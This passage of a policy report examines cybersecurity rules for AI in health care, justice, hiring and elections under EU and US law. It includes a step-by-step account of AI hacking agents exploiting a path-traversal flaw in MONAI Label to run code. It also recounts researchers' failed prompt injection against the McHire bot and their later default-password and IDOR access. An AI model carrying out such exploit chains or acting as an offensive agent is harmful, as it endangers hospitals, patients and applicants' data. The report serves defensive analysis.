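3. It chooses measures against the serious risks. Some will be ordinary, such as narrower credentials, and others AI-specific, such as tests with altered images.
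4. It repeats the assessment throughout the system's life, because both the design and the attacks change.

Measures outside the model can make up for weaknesses inside it. The vendor may be unable to make its model resist tiny changes to a CT image, but it can accept images only from the hospital's archive, over a connection that verifies the sender. An attacker then has to break into the archive first. The report warns that this won't always be enough, and that some high-risk systems built on new AI technology may be unable to comply. If a drafting assistant that reads letters from strangers counts as high-risk, it would be a harder case than the scan service, because attacks would arrive in the letters and the vendor can't block them.

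Nolte and colleagues disagree with part of this. They think Article 15 requires the provider to assess each component separately and then combine the results into a judgement of the whole. In practice, the two methods would overlap heavily, since nobody can assess the scan service without looking at its parts. They could differ for a weak model behind strong defences, because a separate assessment would make the weakness harder to overlook.

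### Criticism of Article 15

Casarosa (2024) argued in *The risk of unreliable standards* that Article 15 covers only the training of a model, not attacks on systems in use. Her example was an attacker who copies a model by observing its answers.

The final text doesn't support this. The duty lasts for the whole lifecycle. Article 15 lists misleading inputs, which reach a model only after training, and confidentiality attacks, which would normally include copying a model through its answers. The text better supports Casarosa's complaint that the requirements lack detail. Article 15 sets no minimum measures and no deadline for installing updates, and Nolte and colleagues add that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or explain how to measure "consistent" performance.

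A more serious criticism for infrastructure is that Article 15 requires organisational measures against accidents but only technical solutions against attacks. Nolte and colleagues point out that other EU cybersecurity laws require both. Organisational measures include deciding who may hold a credential, training staff and checking that someone has set the administrator's password. Organisational failures contributed to several of the 2026 break-ins, including the one at NEAR AI.

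The omission may have only a limited effect. Recital 76 refers to "suitable measures, such as security controls", which needn't be technical. A vendor could also hardly maintain technical solutions for years without assigning someone to do it. Still, Article 15 would give an authority a weak basis for penalising a vendor purely for poor staff training.

### A draft standard that leaves out ordinary security

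Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. For Article 15's rules on attacks, the standard will be *prEN 18282*, a draft by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, authorities will have to presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

Under the draft, a provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The chapter on measures sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five items in Article 15's list. It also has a part on generative AI, which would be relevant to the drafting assistant. The tests include attempts to poison or mislead the model and exercises in which testers act as attackers.

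*Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, describes the standard as covering cybersecurity specifically for AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity". The draft's introduction acknowledges that AI systems also depend on the security of their infrastructure, but leaves that security to existing standards and practices.

It is not obvious which vulnerabilities are specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose checking whether a vulnerability would disappear if the AI model were replaced with rules written by people. A weakness to misleading images would disappear, so it counts as AI-specific, while a missing login on the server would remain and does not. The test gives a stranger result for a model file that runs hidden code when opened. A rule-based system might have no such file, so the weakness would count as AI-specific, even though programs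 that don't use AI can open files just as unsafely.

The draft has the same overlap. Its definitions include attacks through code in model files, theft of a model "through direct access", and theft of what users send to a model. An intruder could commit both kinds of theft with only a stolen cloud password. The standard may therefore lead providers to adopt some ordinary defences where a model or its inputs are at risk. But its guidance on organisational controls, including how to fit AI into a company's general security management, is in an annex of recommendations.

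The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so a vendor that follows the standard should not assume that it has met all of Article 15's rules on attacks. The vendor will need other evidence for the inference server's login, such as an independent security test.

The standard, prEN 18282, is also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC held the public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only a standard on quality management. If prEN 18282 appears on time, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eleven months to apply it before December 2027. The presumption of conformity will begin only once the Commission has cited the standard.

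The standards bodies can skip the usual formal vote to save time if the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will then hold any comments from the enquiry for the next version. The first edition may therefore leave out additions on infrastructure requested during the enquiry.

### Which laws cover the rest

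Several other EU laws deal with ordinary security, but most of them apply only to certain products or organisations.

| Law | Who has to comply | What it covers | Does compliance count towards Article 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products | The product's code, default settings and updates | Yes, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers Article 15 |
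| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including health care and cloud computing | The organisation's own systems, backups and suppliers | Not automatically |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Their computer systems and contracts with technology suppliers | Not automatically |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | The security of that data | Not automatically |

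The Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) is the closest thing the EU has to a security law for software. From 11 December 2027, its main duties require makers to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and to provide security updates. These rules address insecure defaults like those that left many AI servers open to strangers. The law exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially.

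A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only if the maker's declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. If the declaration covers logins and updates but not poisoned training data, the maker still has to deal with poisoning. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. A certificate under the voluntary scheme created by the EU's Cybersecurity Act can count in a similar way.

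NIS2 and DORA have no such shortcut because they regulate organisations, not products. NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to manage their security risks, including by controlling access, keeping backups and checking suppliers. Each country implements it through its own laws, so the details vary. Proposals to amend NIS2 were still under negotiation when the Omnibus entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. DORA has applied since January 2025 and sets more detailed rules for finance. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must manage the risk that its AI supplier fails, whatever the AI Act requires of the supplier.

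These laws might not directly cover the scan vendor. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. DORA doesn't apply to health care. NIS2 usually leaves out companies with fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue, so it would probably cover the vendor's cloud provider and the hospital it supplies, but perhaps not the vendor. NIS2 would then affect the vendor's servers mainly through the hospital's duty to check its suppliers.

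A small company that sells CV-sorting software purely as an online service could be in a similar position, because the Cyber Resilience Act mostly covers products, not standalone services. Both companies would still have to meet Article 15 and the GDPR, but they would lack detailed, binding rules on how a small provider should secure the servers its AI runs on.

Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. However, the rule exempts free and open-source tools, which would include many inference servers and gateways. If a flaw in one of these tools has no fix, the provider can't use the rule to demand help from the maintainers, and it remains responsible for the system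 it sells.

### What the hospital has to do

Most of these duties fall on the provider. As the deployer, the hospital must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. If the vendor's instructions require hospitals to replace their keys every 90 days and keep the routing program on a separate network, the hospital has to arrange both. If the instructions don't cover the image archive, the AI Act adds little about how to protect it, and the hospital has to look to NIS2 and the rules for health care.

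Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep the logs under their control for at least six months and report serious incidents. If the hospital has reason to think the service poses a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend its use. Because the hospital may have to work without the service, a manual fallback is more important than the optional wording of Article 15 suggests.

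A hospital that runs AI on its own machines may take on far more obligations. If it adapts a general model to sort scans by urgency and puts the result into service under its own name, it becomes the provider and must meet Article 15 itself, including for the inference server it installed.

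## What resilience does AI in health care need, and what do the rules demand?

A hospital that adapts its own model needs example scans with the bleeds outlined. MONAI Label, an open-source server, suggests outlines with an AI model, lets radiologists correct them in their usual viewing software, and can then train a model on the results. In September 2026, attackers used a zero-day to take over a copy of MONAI Label.

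The victim was a university in East Asia, not a hospital, and nobody has reported harm to patients. The attackers ran AI agents on Cairn, an open-source program for testing an organisation's defences, and made the common mistake of leaving its control server open to the internet without a login, according to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's security researchers found the server on 10 September and could reconstruct the attack from the full history of prompts and results.

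The operator had given the agents a list of university addresses and one goal, to get a command line on the machines. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) and Constantin together describe what happened on the imaging server:

1. The agents mapped the server's interface and found a function for uploading images. MONAI Label runs without a login by default, so the agents needed no password.
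2. The function takes the image's name from the request and adds it to the path of the storage folder. It did not check for names that contain instructions to move up a folder, so a caller could save a file elsewhere on the machine. The agents were writing files about 11 minutes after they began mapping.
3. In a later session, they saved a file of code under a name that Python looks for and runs whenever it starts.
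4. They asked the server to train a model, which is one of its normal functions. This started a new Python process, which ran their code and gave them full control of the machine.

Elsewhere, the agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another university's GPU server, but both attempts failed. The flaw in MONAI Label was evidently easy to find, so the 11 minutes are a poor guide to how quickly such agents could break into better software.

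Amazon linked the campaign to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the targets, but did not identify a government behind it. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers used the flaw to breach a second university, but The Hacker News reports that Amazon believes this and has not confirmed it.

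The maintainers added a fix to the public source code on 19 October. *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026), by the security company Suriq, dates the first release containing the fix, version 0.8.6, to 22 November. For those 34 days, anyone could read the fix and work out the flaw, but research groups that install only packaged releases had no fixed version to install. Version 0.8.8, released three days after 0.8.6, fixed two more critical flaws.

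### What happens to patients when hospital systems stop

The best evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which software locks an organisation's files until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to payment records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

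Hospitals under attack send ambulances elsewhere, so they treat a different mix of patients than they did before. To avoid this bias, the researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, compares these patients with patients discharged in the five weeks before the attack, makes the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtracts the second difference from the first. The subtraction is necessary because people in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than people who have recently gone home.

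The draft covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Among patients already in hospital when an attack started, the death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, compared with other hospitals in the same state, though the statistical support was borderline (p = 0.07). Compared with hospitals attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or 36%. These estimates amount to roughly 8 to 12 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. The increase was larger in the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care.

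However, the draft found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have hastened the deaths of some patients who would have died within weeks anyway. The 30-day measure may also be too noisy to show the effect, since it includes many deaths unrelated to the hospital's computers. The study is still good evidence that attacks endanger patients, but the number of deaths they cause is less certain than the percentage makes it seem.

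*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites one study's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, about one a month. The national total could be higher, because most younger patients have other insurance and so aren't counted.

Neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths there. But Straw and colleagues cite a study in which survival without serious brain damage after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one under attack. That result probably depends on very few patients, since one survivor in 22 would give a rate of 4.5%. Both findings could also be true, because a crowded emergency department may be deadly for someone whose heart has stopped but make little difference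 to the average patient.

The effects on imaging are especially relevant to the scan service. Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week of an attack, the largest drop for any service type in the draft. *When all computers shut down*, a study of a teaching hospital that lost every computer, found that activity rose by 30% when the medical records and laboratory system came back and by 50% when the image archive did. A hospital should therefore restore the archive among the first systems, and certainly before the AI that sorts its contents.

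Attacks on suppliers can do as much damage as attacks on hospitals. In February 2024, attackers used a stolen credential to get into Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the remote-access portal the attackers used did not require a second login step. After the attack, pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals could not send bills or get approval for treatments. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74% of responding hospitals said the attack had directly affected patient care.

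Four months later, ransomware stopped Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. Without its systems, the hospitals could not match donated blood to patients at the usual speed, so they relied on type O blood, which is safe for most people. National stocks ran low. The two worst-affected hospital groups postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations and other procedures. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of harm and one confirmed death.

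Not every attack has such severe effects. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that the 2017 ransomware reduced admissions at infected English hospitals by about 6% a day, while total activity across the health service did not change significantly. All of these cases involved the loss of basic systems, such as records and laboratories. Losing only the tool that sorts scans would do much less harm, because radiologists would still have the scans.

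### How dependence on AI changes the danger

Staff notice ransomware at once, but an unnoticed change to a triage model gives the hospital no reason to start its emergency plan. Research on hospital attacks barely covers this kind of harm, perhaps because it is hard to detect.

The closest example in Straw and colleagues' review comes from an anonymous Reddit post. A member of staff described a birth during which a monitor was tracking the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's, and nobody realised for a while. The baby died. The post is unverified and does not describe deliberate manipulation, but it shows how a plausible false reading can delay help for longer than a blank screen would.

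The scan service has an advantage here because a radiologist eventually reads every scan and so provides the correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital finds two brain bleeds a day and the model normally misses 10% of them. An attacker then changes the service so that it misses 40%. Over five days the hospital would find ten bleeds, and the model would miss about four of them instead of the usual one.

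If somebody compares the flags with the radiologists' findings and investigates when at least four of ten bleeds have no flag, the chance of catching the attack in those five days is about 62%. An unaltered model would trigger an investigation about 1% of the time. Waiting for 20 bleeds and investigating when at least six have no flag raises the chance to 87%, with about the same rate of false alarms, but takes ten days. Without a comparison, the change could go unnoticed for months, because each radiologist would see only an occasional miss of the kind they expect.

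Detection takes longer if the attacker alters results for only one make of scanner, because the hospital then has to compare each make separately, with fewer cases for each. The method doesn't work for a drafting assistant whose text the radiologist edits, because if the radiologist accepts a wrong sentence, the hospital has no correct answer to compare it with.

Relying on AI can also affect how well staff work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop. If the effect is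 real, doctors become less able to work without the AI while it is running well, and the hospital may not notice until the AI stops.

Hospitals already have this problem with simpler software. Straw and colleagues describe intensive care units that leave dose calculations to computers, and cancer doctors who had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory during an attack. In the ransomware study, patient numbers took two to three weeks to recover, so a manual fallback has to last for weeks. Radiologists who can make up for a missing triage tool by working late one night may not be able to do so for 20 nights in a row.

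### The rules in the United States

A tool that reorders scans is a medical device under American law, so its maker needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has made security part of that decision for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The maker must:

- have a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing flaws after the device goes on sale
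- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that "the device and related systems" are secure, and provide updates, as soon as possible for the most dangerous flaws
- give the FDA a list of the software components in the device, including open-source ones.

The phrase "related systems" makes clear that the new US law covers the infrastructure around a device, a point the EU's AI Act leaves to interpretation. Under FDA guidance, which the agency revised in June 2025 to cover the new law, these systems include update servers and connections to a hospital's network. The scan vendor would therefore have to consider much of its infrastructure as well as its model. The guidance also recommends a threat model and tests by people who try to break in. Makers may choose other methods, but the FDA can refuse a device if it finds the evidence inadequate.

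A component list helps most after somebody publishes a flaw. If a hospital has the vendor's list and it includes SGLang, the hospital can ask about a new SGLang flaw the same day instead of waiting for the vendor to discover that its product is affected. The list doesn't help against a zero-day. A maker has to meet the law only when it applies for clearance, so a device from 2020 can stay in use without meeting it until the maker makes a change that needs a new application.

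Hospitals have their own duties under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The rule covers electronic health information that can identify a patient, and it also binds contractors who handle that information for a hospital. The existing rule requires hospitals to analyse their risks, verify who is using their systems, back up data and plan for emergencies. Hospitals can replace some other measures, including encryption, with alternatives if they document a good reason.

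In January 2025 the US health department proposed a much stricter version, which would remove most of that choice. Hospitals would have to:

- encrypt patient data
- require a second login step
- divide their networks into separate parts
- fix critical flaws within 15 days of a patch becoming available
- be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours.

The 72-hour rule would be a large improvement on the two to three weeks in the ransomware study, and Change Healthcare's portal lacked the second login step that the proposal would require. But the older requirements apply until a final rule takes effect.

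### The rules in the European Union

EU law covers the scan service through its medical device rules. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment, so it counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Article 15 of the Act will not apply to it until August 2028, but the Medical Device Regulation already requires its makers to follow the state of the art in information security. They must also tell hospitals which security measures the surrounding network needs, including protection against unauthorised access.

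This last duty is useful for AI that runs partly inside the hospital, because an investigator can later tell whether the vendor or the hospital failed to do its part. NIS2 covers the hospital's other systems.

The European Commission also published an action plan for hospital cybersecurity in January 2025. It proposed a support centre at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, along with an early-warning service, a rapid-response service and vouchers to help small hospitals pay for security. The plan creates no new legal duties. Funding and help with incidents may be worth more to a small hospital than another requirement, but hospitals that do not ask for help will benefit little.

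### Which rules would have prevented the MONAI Label attack?

None of these rules applied to the victim, which was outside the United States and the EU, but it is useful to ask what they would have done for a similar server in an American or European institution.

| Rule | Does it cover a research server like this one? | Would following it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical-device law | No, unless somebody markets it for clinical use | Probably, if testing before sale had found the flaw |
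| HIPAA Security Rule, current version | Only if a hospital or its contractor keeps identifiable scans on it | Probably, because users would have to prove who they are |
| HIPAA Security Rule, proposed version | The same | Very probably, because of the separate network as well |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No, unless its maker intends it for medical use | Probably, for the same reason as the US device law |
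| AI Act, Article 15 | No, if its only purpose is research | Probably, once it applies |
| NIS2 | Hospitals usually, universities only in some countries | Probably, if access controls covered this server |

A deadline for installing updates would have made no difference in September, because no update existed until more than ten weeks later. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November and gave federal agencies three days to act. That deadline may have protected other servers, but it did not apply to universities or private hospitals.

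A login would have kept out these agents, which had no account. MONAI's *What's New* shows that the software has supported logins since version 0.7.0, so the operator could have turned one on. But a login would not have removed the flaw. Suriq explains that a user with the ordinary role of annotator could still have exploited it, and an attacker might have stolen such a user's password. A firewall that admitted only the research group's machines would also have kept the agents out. The project's instructions include a warning that the server is not meant to be exposed to the internet.

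Running MONAI Label under an account with few permissions would have limited the damage. The agents could write only where the server's account could write, and they gained full control because that account had administrator rights. Testing could have prevented the attack. If agents could find the flaw in minutes, the maintainers could probably have found it first with similar tools. Device law would require a commercial maker to do this kind of work, but MONAI Label is free research software, and its last release before the attack was in 2024.

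The main gap is therefore in the rules' scope. Device law depends on a product's intended purpose, and a labelling server used for research has no clinical purpose, even if it is in a hospital, holds copies of patients' scans and connects to the image archive. An attacker who controls the server could copy the scans or change the outlines used to train the hospital's next model. That model may be a regulated device by the time it reaches patients, but its maker would have to trace any resulting errors back to the server.

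HIPAA and NIS2 come closer to filling this gap because they apply to the organisation and its data, but they work only if the hospital knows that the server exists. Suriq notes that research groups often start such servers with a single command, outside the central IT department's update schedule. Detecting an attack afterwards is also a weak substitute for preventing one. Greig reports a warning from Amazon's security chief that an agent can finish its work before many security teams have assessed the first alert.

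## What do the rules demand for AI in justice, hiring and elections?

In the United States, a regulator can keep a medical AI tool with poor security off the market, but courts, employers and election offices can usually buy AI without a regulator's approval. The security rules they must follow come mostly from laws about particular kinds of data, from contracts and from their own policies.

### AI in police stations and courtrooms

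*AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a student report from Stanford Law School, describes AI use at nearly every stage of a criminal case. Police use it to analyse digital evidence and draft reports. Prosecutors use it to manage the material they share with the defence and to support charging decisions. Judges receive risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime, and may also use language models to summarise records.

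The US Justice Department's 2025 inventory has 315 AI entries, 188 of them in active use, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. About 62% of those in active use (roughly 117) serve law enforcement. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* reports 50 uses at the FBI, more than double its previous number. These inventories probably miss much informal use. A Council on Criminal Justice task force (2026) noted that staff increasingly use general chatbots and agents for research and drafting, and recommended that each agency write a policy for this.

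These tools rely on criminal-history databases, court filing systems, stores of evidence and the vendors' cloud accounts. A false entry in one of them can change a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risk tool recommends detention at six points and adds two for each missed hearing. A defendant with four points would be released. If an intruder adds one missed hearing to the county's database, the score rises to six and the tool recommends detention. The tool still adds the points correctly, so testing it would not reveal the problem. The defendant would recognise the false entry only if the defence sees the inputs as well as the score.

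The original recording offers some protection against errors in AI-drafted reports. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes police reports from camera footage. Astrachan and colleagues spoke to a prosecutor in King County, Washington, who decided not to accept such reports, partly because Axon would not share data on how often the tool makes things up. Anyone who doubts a report can check it against the footage, whether the error came from the model or from an intruder. This check works only if the intruder couldn't also change the footage, so it matters whether the same cloud login gives access to both the reports and the footage.

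### The break-in at the federal courts

American federal courts keep their filings in a system called CM/ECF. Most filings are public, but judges seal some, such as those that could identify an informant. On 7 August 2025, the courts' administrative office confirmed "escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" on the system. Its statement, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* (U.S. Courts, 2025), does not include details of what the attackers took.

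Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) gives more detail, based on two unnamed people and part of a report on the breach. The attackers got in using stolen credentials and a flaw in an outdated server, had access for several years, and searched specifically for sealed records. The claim that they worked for Russia is less certain than how they got in, because it comes from the unnamed people and the report does not identify the attackers.

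Attackers had already breached the courts' system in 2020, and the 2025 attack exploited similar weaknesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026). In *Wyden Calls For Independent Review of Federal Judicial Cybersecurity*, Senator Ron Wyden accuses the courts of refusing to require basic protections after the first attack. The courts said in 2023 that they had spent the years since 2020 studying their vulnerabilities and developing fixes. But they did not announce until May 2025 that they had begun to introduce a second login step, which would have made a stolen password much less useful.

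The quickest remedy was to take documents offline. Some courts ordered lawyers to submit sealed records on paper. In September 2025, more than 20 courts stopped anyone from viewing sealed documents electronically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). This also keeps the documents from any AI tool connected to the filing system, but most of that protection is lost if a clerk scans a paper copy and pastes the text into a chatbot.

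A replacement system will take longer. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026) estimates the cost at $700–800 million over six years. The courts plan to have all civil and criminal cases in a secure cloud by the end of 2027. To help pay, they will raise the fee for reading records online from 10 to 12 cents a page for five years. The current fee brings in about $147 million a year, so the increase will add about $29 million a year if people read as much as before. Over five years, that would cover roughly a fifth of the cost.

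Nobody has reported that the attackers altered a filing or interfered with an AI tool. The breach shows that a determined attacker could stay for years inside a system that such tools would depend on. An attacker who could also write to the system might change the record that a language model summarises for a judge. A lawyer in the case would probably notice a changed motion but might miss a changed exhibit 900 pages into the record.

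A contractor's failure can also stop the courts' work. In October 2026, an attack on the defence company BAE Systems disrupted the centre that sends notices for every federal bankruptcy court, according to U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations* (2026). *Federal bankruptcy courts dealing with outages after contractor cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that production of notices stopped completely. A creditor who never receives a notice may miss the deadline for claiming money. All the courts used the same contractor, so none could take over for the others.

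### Rules for police and courts

The most detailed American rules are in the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024). They protect criminal justice information, which includes fingerprints and criminal histories from the FBI's systems. Everyone with access to it, including private contractors, must follow them. Version 6.0 of the policy added requirements on suppliers, developers' testing and continuous monitoring.

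The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) summarises version 6.1, which took effect on 26 June 2026. Agencies must now check at least monthly, instead of quarterly, whether their systems have the latest security updates. They should also report a suspected incident at once, without waiting for confirmation. Texas DPS, the state's public safety department, highlights stronger requirements for a second login step wherever people access the data. In separate advice on ransomware, Texas DPS still tells agencies to call "immediately once confirmed", which officers could easily read as permission to wait.

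None of the changes California lists concerns AI, but the policy still applies to AI companies that receive FBI data. If a police department sends criminal histories to a company whose model summarises them, the company has to comply. A tool that only analyses a shop's camera footage may never receive FBI data and could fall outside the policy, even if somebody goes to prison because of its output.

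The policy's rules on updates and logins address both entry routes that Bloomberg described at the federal courts, but the courts' filing system follows the judiciary's own security framework. Wyden told Court Watch that the courts should have to meet the same minimum standards as the executive branch. The U.S. Senate's *Open Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill he co-sponsored in June, would require less. It would legally require a new filing system to comply with the judiciary's framework at all times, but the courts would still write that framework. If enacted, the bill would give the courts at least five years to deliver the system.

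The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that police use to judge the reliability of evidence or the risk that somebody will offend. (The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality.) The list also includes tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Software that only schedules hearings or removes names from judgments is not high-risk. The listed tools will have to meet Article 15 from December 2027.

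Until then, police and courts have few specific duties to secure their AI. NIS2 leaves out the judiciary and most law enforcement bodies. Data protection law does require police and courts to secure personal data, which would cover a defendant's file and probably any score calculated from it.

### The McHire exposure

Employers use AI to advertise jobs, sort applications, interview candidates and schedule shifts. Most rent it from a vendor, so one company may hold applicants' data for hundreds of employers. The theft at the recruiting firm Mercor began with a compromised software library, but a case from 2025 required much less skill.

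McHire is a recruiting service used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees. Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, which collects their details and gives them a personality test. In ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe how they got in:

1. They applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia. This failed, apparently because the bot could give only prepared answers.
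2. On the login page for restaurant owners, they found a link for Paradox.ai's staff. They entered "123456" as both the username and the password, and it worked. They were now administrators of a test restaurant.
3. They applied for a job at the test restaurant and watched how the site fetched their application. It asked an internal interface for a record by number, about 64,185,742.
4. They asked for a slightly lower number and received a real applicant's name and contact details.

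The last step is called an insecure direct object reference. The interface checked that the caller had logged in, but not whether the caller was allowed to access that record. It also returned a token for logging in as the applicant. An attacker might have been able to use the token to change the applicant's answers, though the researchers do not report trying this.

News reports often give 64 million as the number of victims, but that figure is unconfirmed and comes from the record number. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that the researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained personal details, and that most records in the system were not tied to a candidate. If that is right, fewer than about 32 million records had personal details, and these probably covered fewer people, since some would have applied more than once. The sample of seven is only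 weak evidence against Paradox.ai's claim, because if exactly half of all records had personal details, a random seven would include at least five of them 23% of the time.

Paradox.ai also wrote that no other outsider had used the test account, which nobody had logged into since 2019. This is reassuring about the password but less so about the second flaw, which Carroll and Curry say anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited. The company would therefore also need to check what every ordinary restaurant account had requested.

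The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next day that it had resolved both problems. McDonald's said it had required an immediate fix and holds its suppliers to high standards of data protection, Communications of the ACM reports.

Paradox.ai had also passed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, another common security standard, in 2019. When Krebs on Security (2025) asked how this was possible with such a password in use, the company replied that its contractors did not then have to meet its internal standards. Its yearly external penetration tests had also missed the flaw in the interface. In June 2025, malware stole hundreds of passwords from one of its developers in Vietnam, including the login to the system that controls access to its other services. Paradox.ai said few of the stolen passwords still worked. Some had only seven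 digits, so a modern computer could try all ten million combinations almost instantly.

### Do hiring laws require any security?

The best-known American laws on AI in hiring are about discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses certain tools, a public summary of the results, and notice to candidates. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it. Neither law sets rules for passwords or updates, so an employer could have complied with both while using McHire with its security flaws.

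A bias audit would also be poor at detecting tampering. New York's audits compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 36% of women, a ratio of 0.90. An intruder then makes it reject a random tenth of the applicants it would have selected. The rates fall to 36% and 32.4%, but the ratio, which is the audit's main figure, is still 0.90. If the intruder targeted women instead, the next audit might reveal it, but that could be up to a year later.

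Some anti-discrimination rules may increase the amount of data a thief can steal. California's regulations, for example, require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. Investigators need old records to prove discrimination, but keeping them gives each employer more data to protect.

The security duties come from more general laws. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose poor security is unfair to consumers or contradicts their promises. Many states require reasonable protection for certain personal data, but some define that data narrowly. New York State's law, for example, covers Social Security numbers but not a name and telephone number alone. Paradox.ai stressed that the exposed data included no Social Security numbers, which matters both legally and to the applicants.

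EU law is broader, because the GDPR covers all personal data, including a telephone number. A service that lets any logged-in restaurant retrieve any applicant's record through an internal interface would already violate it. Tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates are also on the AI Act's high-risk list, with the same December 2027 date as the police and court tools. However, the Act's Article 15 covers tampering more clearly than theft.

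### AI before and after the vote

Election offices mostly use AI for administration. Matching software compares the voter roll with other records to find people who have moved or died. Some American counties use software to compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with one on file. Chatbots, including ones that election offices don't run, answer questions about where and when to vote.

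These tools depend on voter databases, stored signatures, websites and outside vendors. In 2016, Russian military hackers got into Illinois's voter database through a flaw in a website. The US Senate's intelligence committee later concluded that they could have deleted or changed voters' records, though it knew of no evidence that they did. If an intruder changed thousands of addresses, a model that looks for people who have moved could flag those voters for removal, even while working as intended.

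US federal law requires "adequate" technological security against unauthorised access to the statewide voter list, but doesn't define "adequate". It also lets people whose names are missing from the roll cast a provisional ballot, which officials count if they find that the person was eligible. This reduces the damage if someone tampers with the list, but long queues and extra forms may still keep people from voting.

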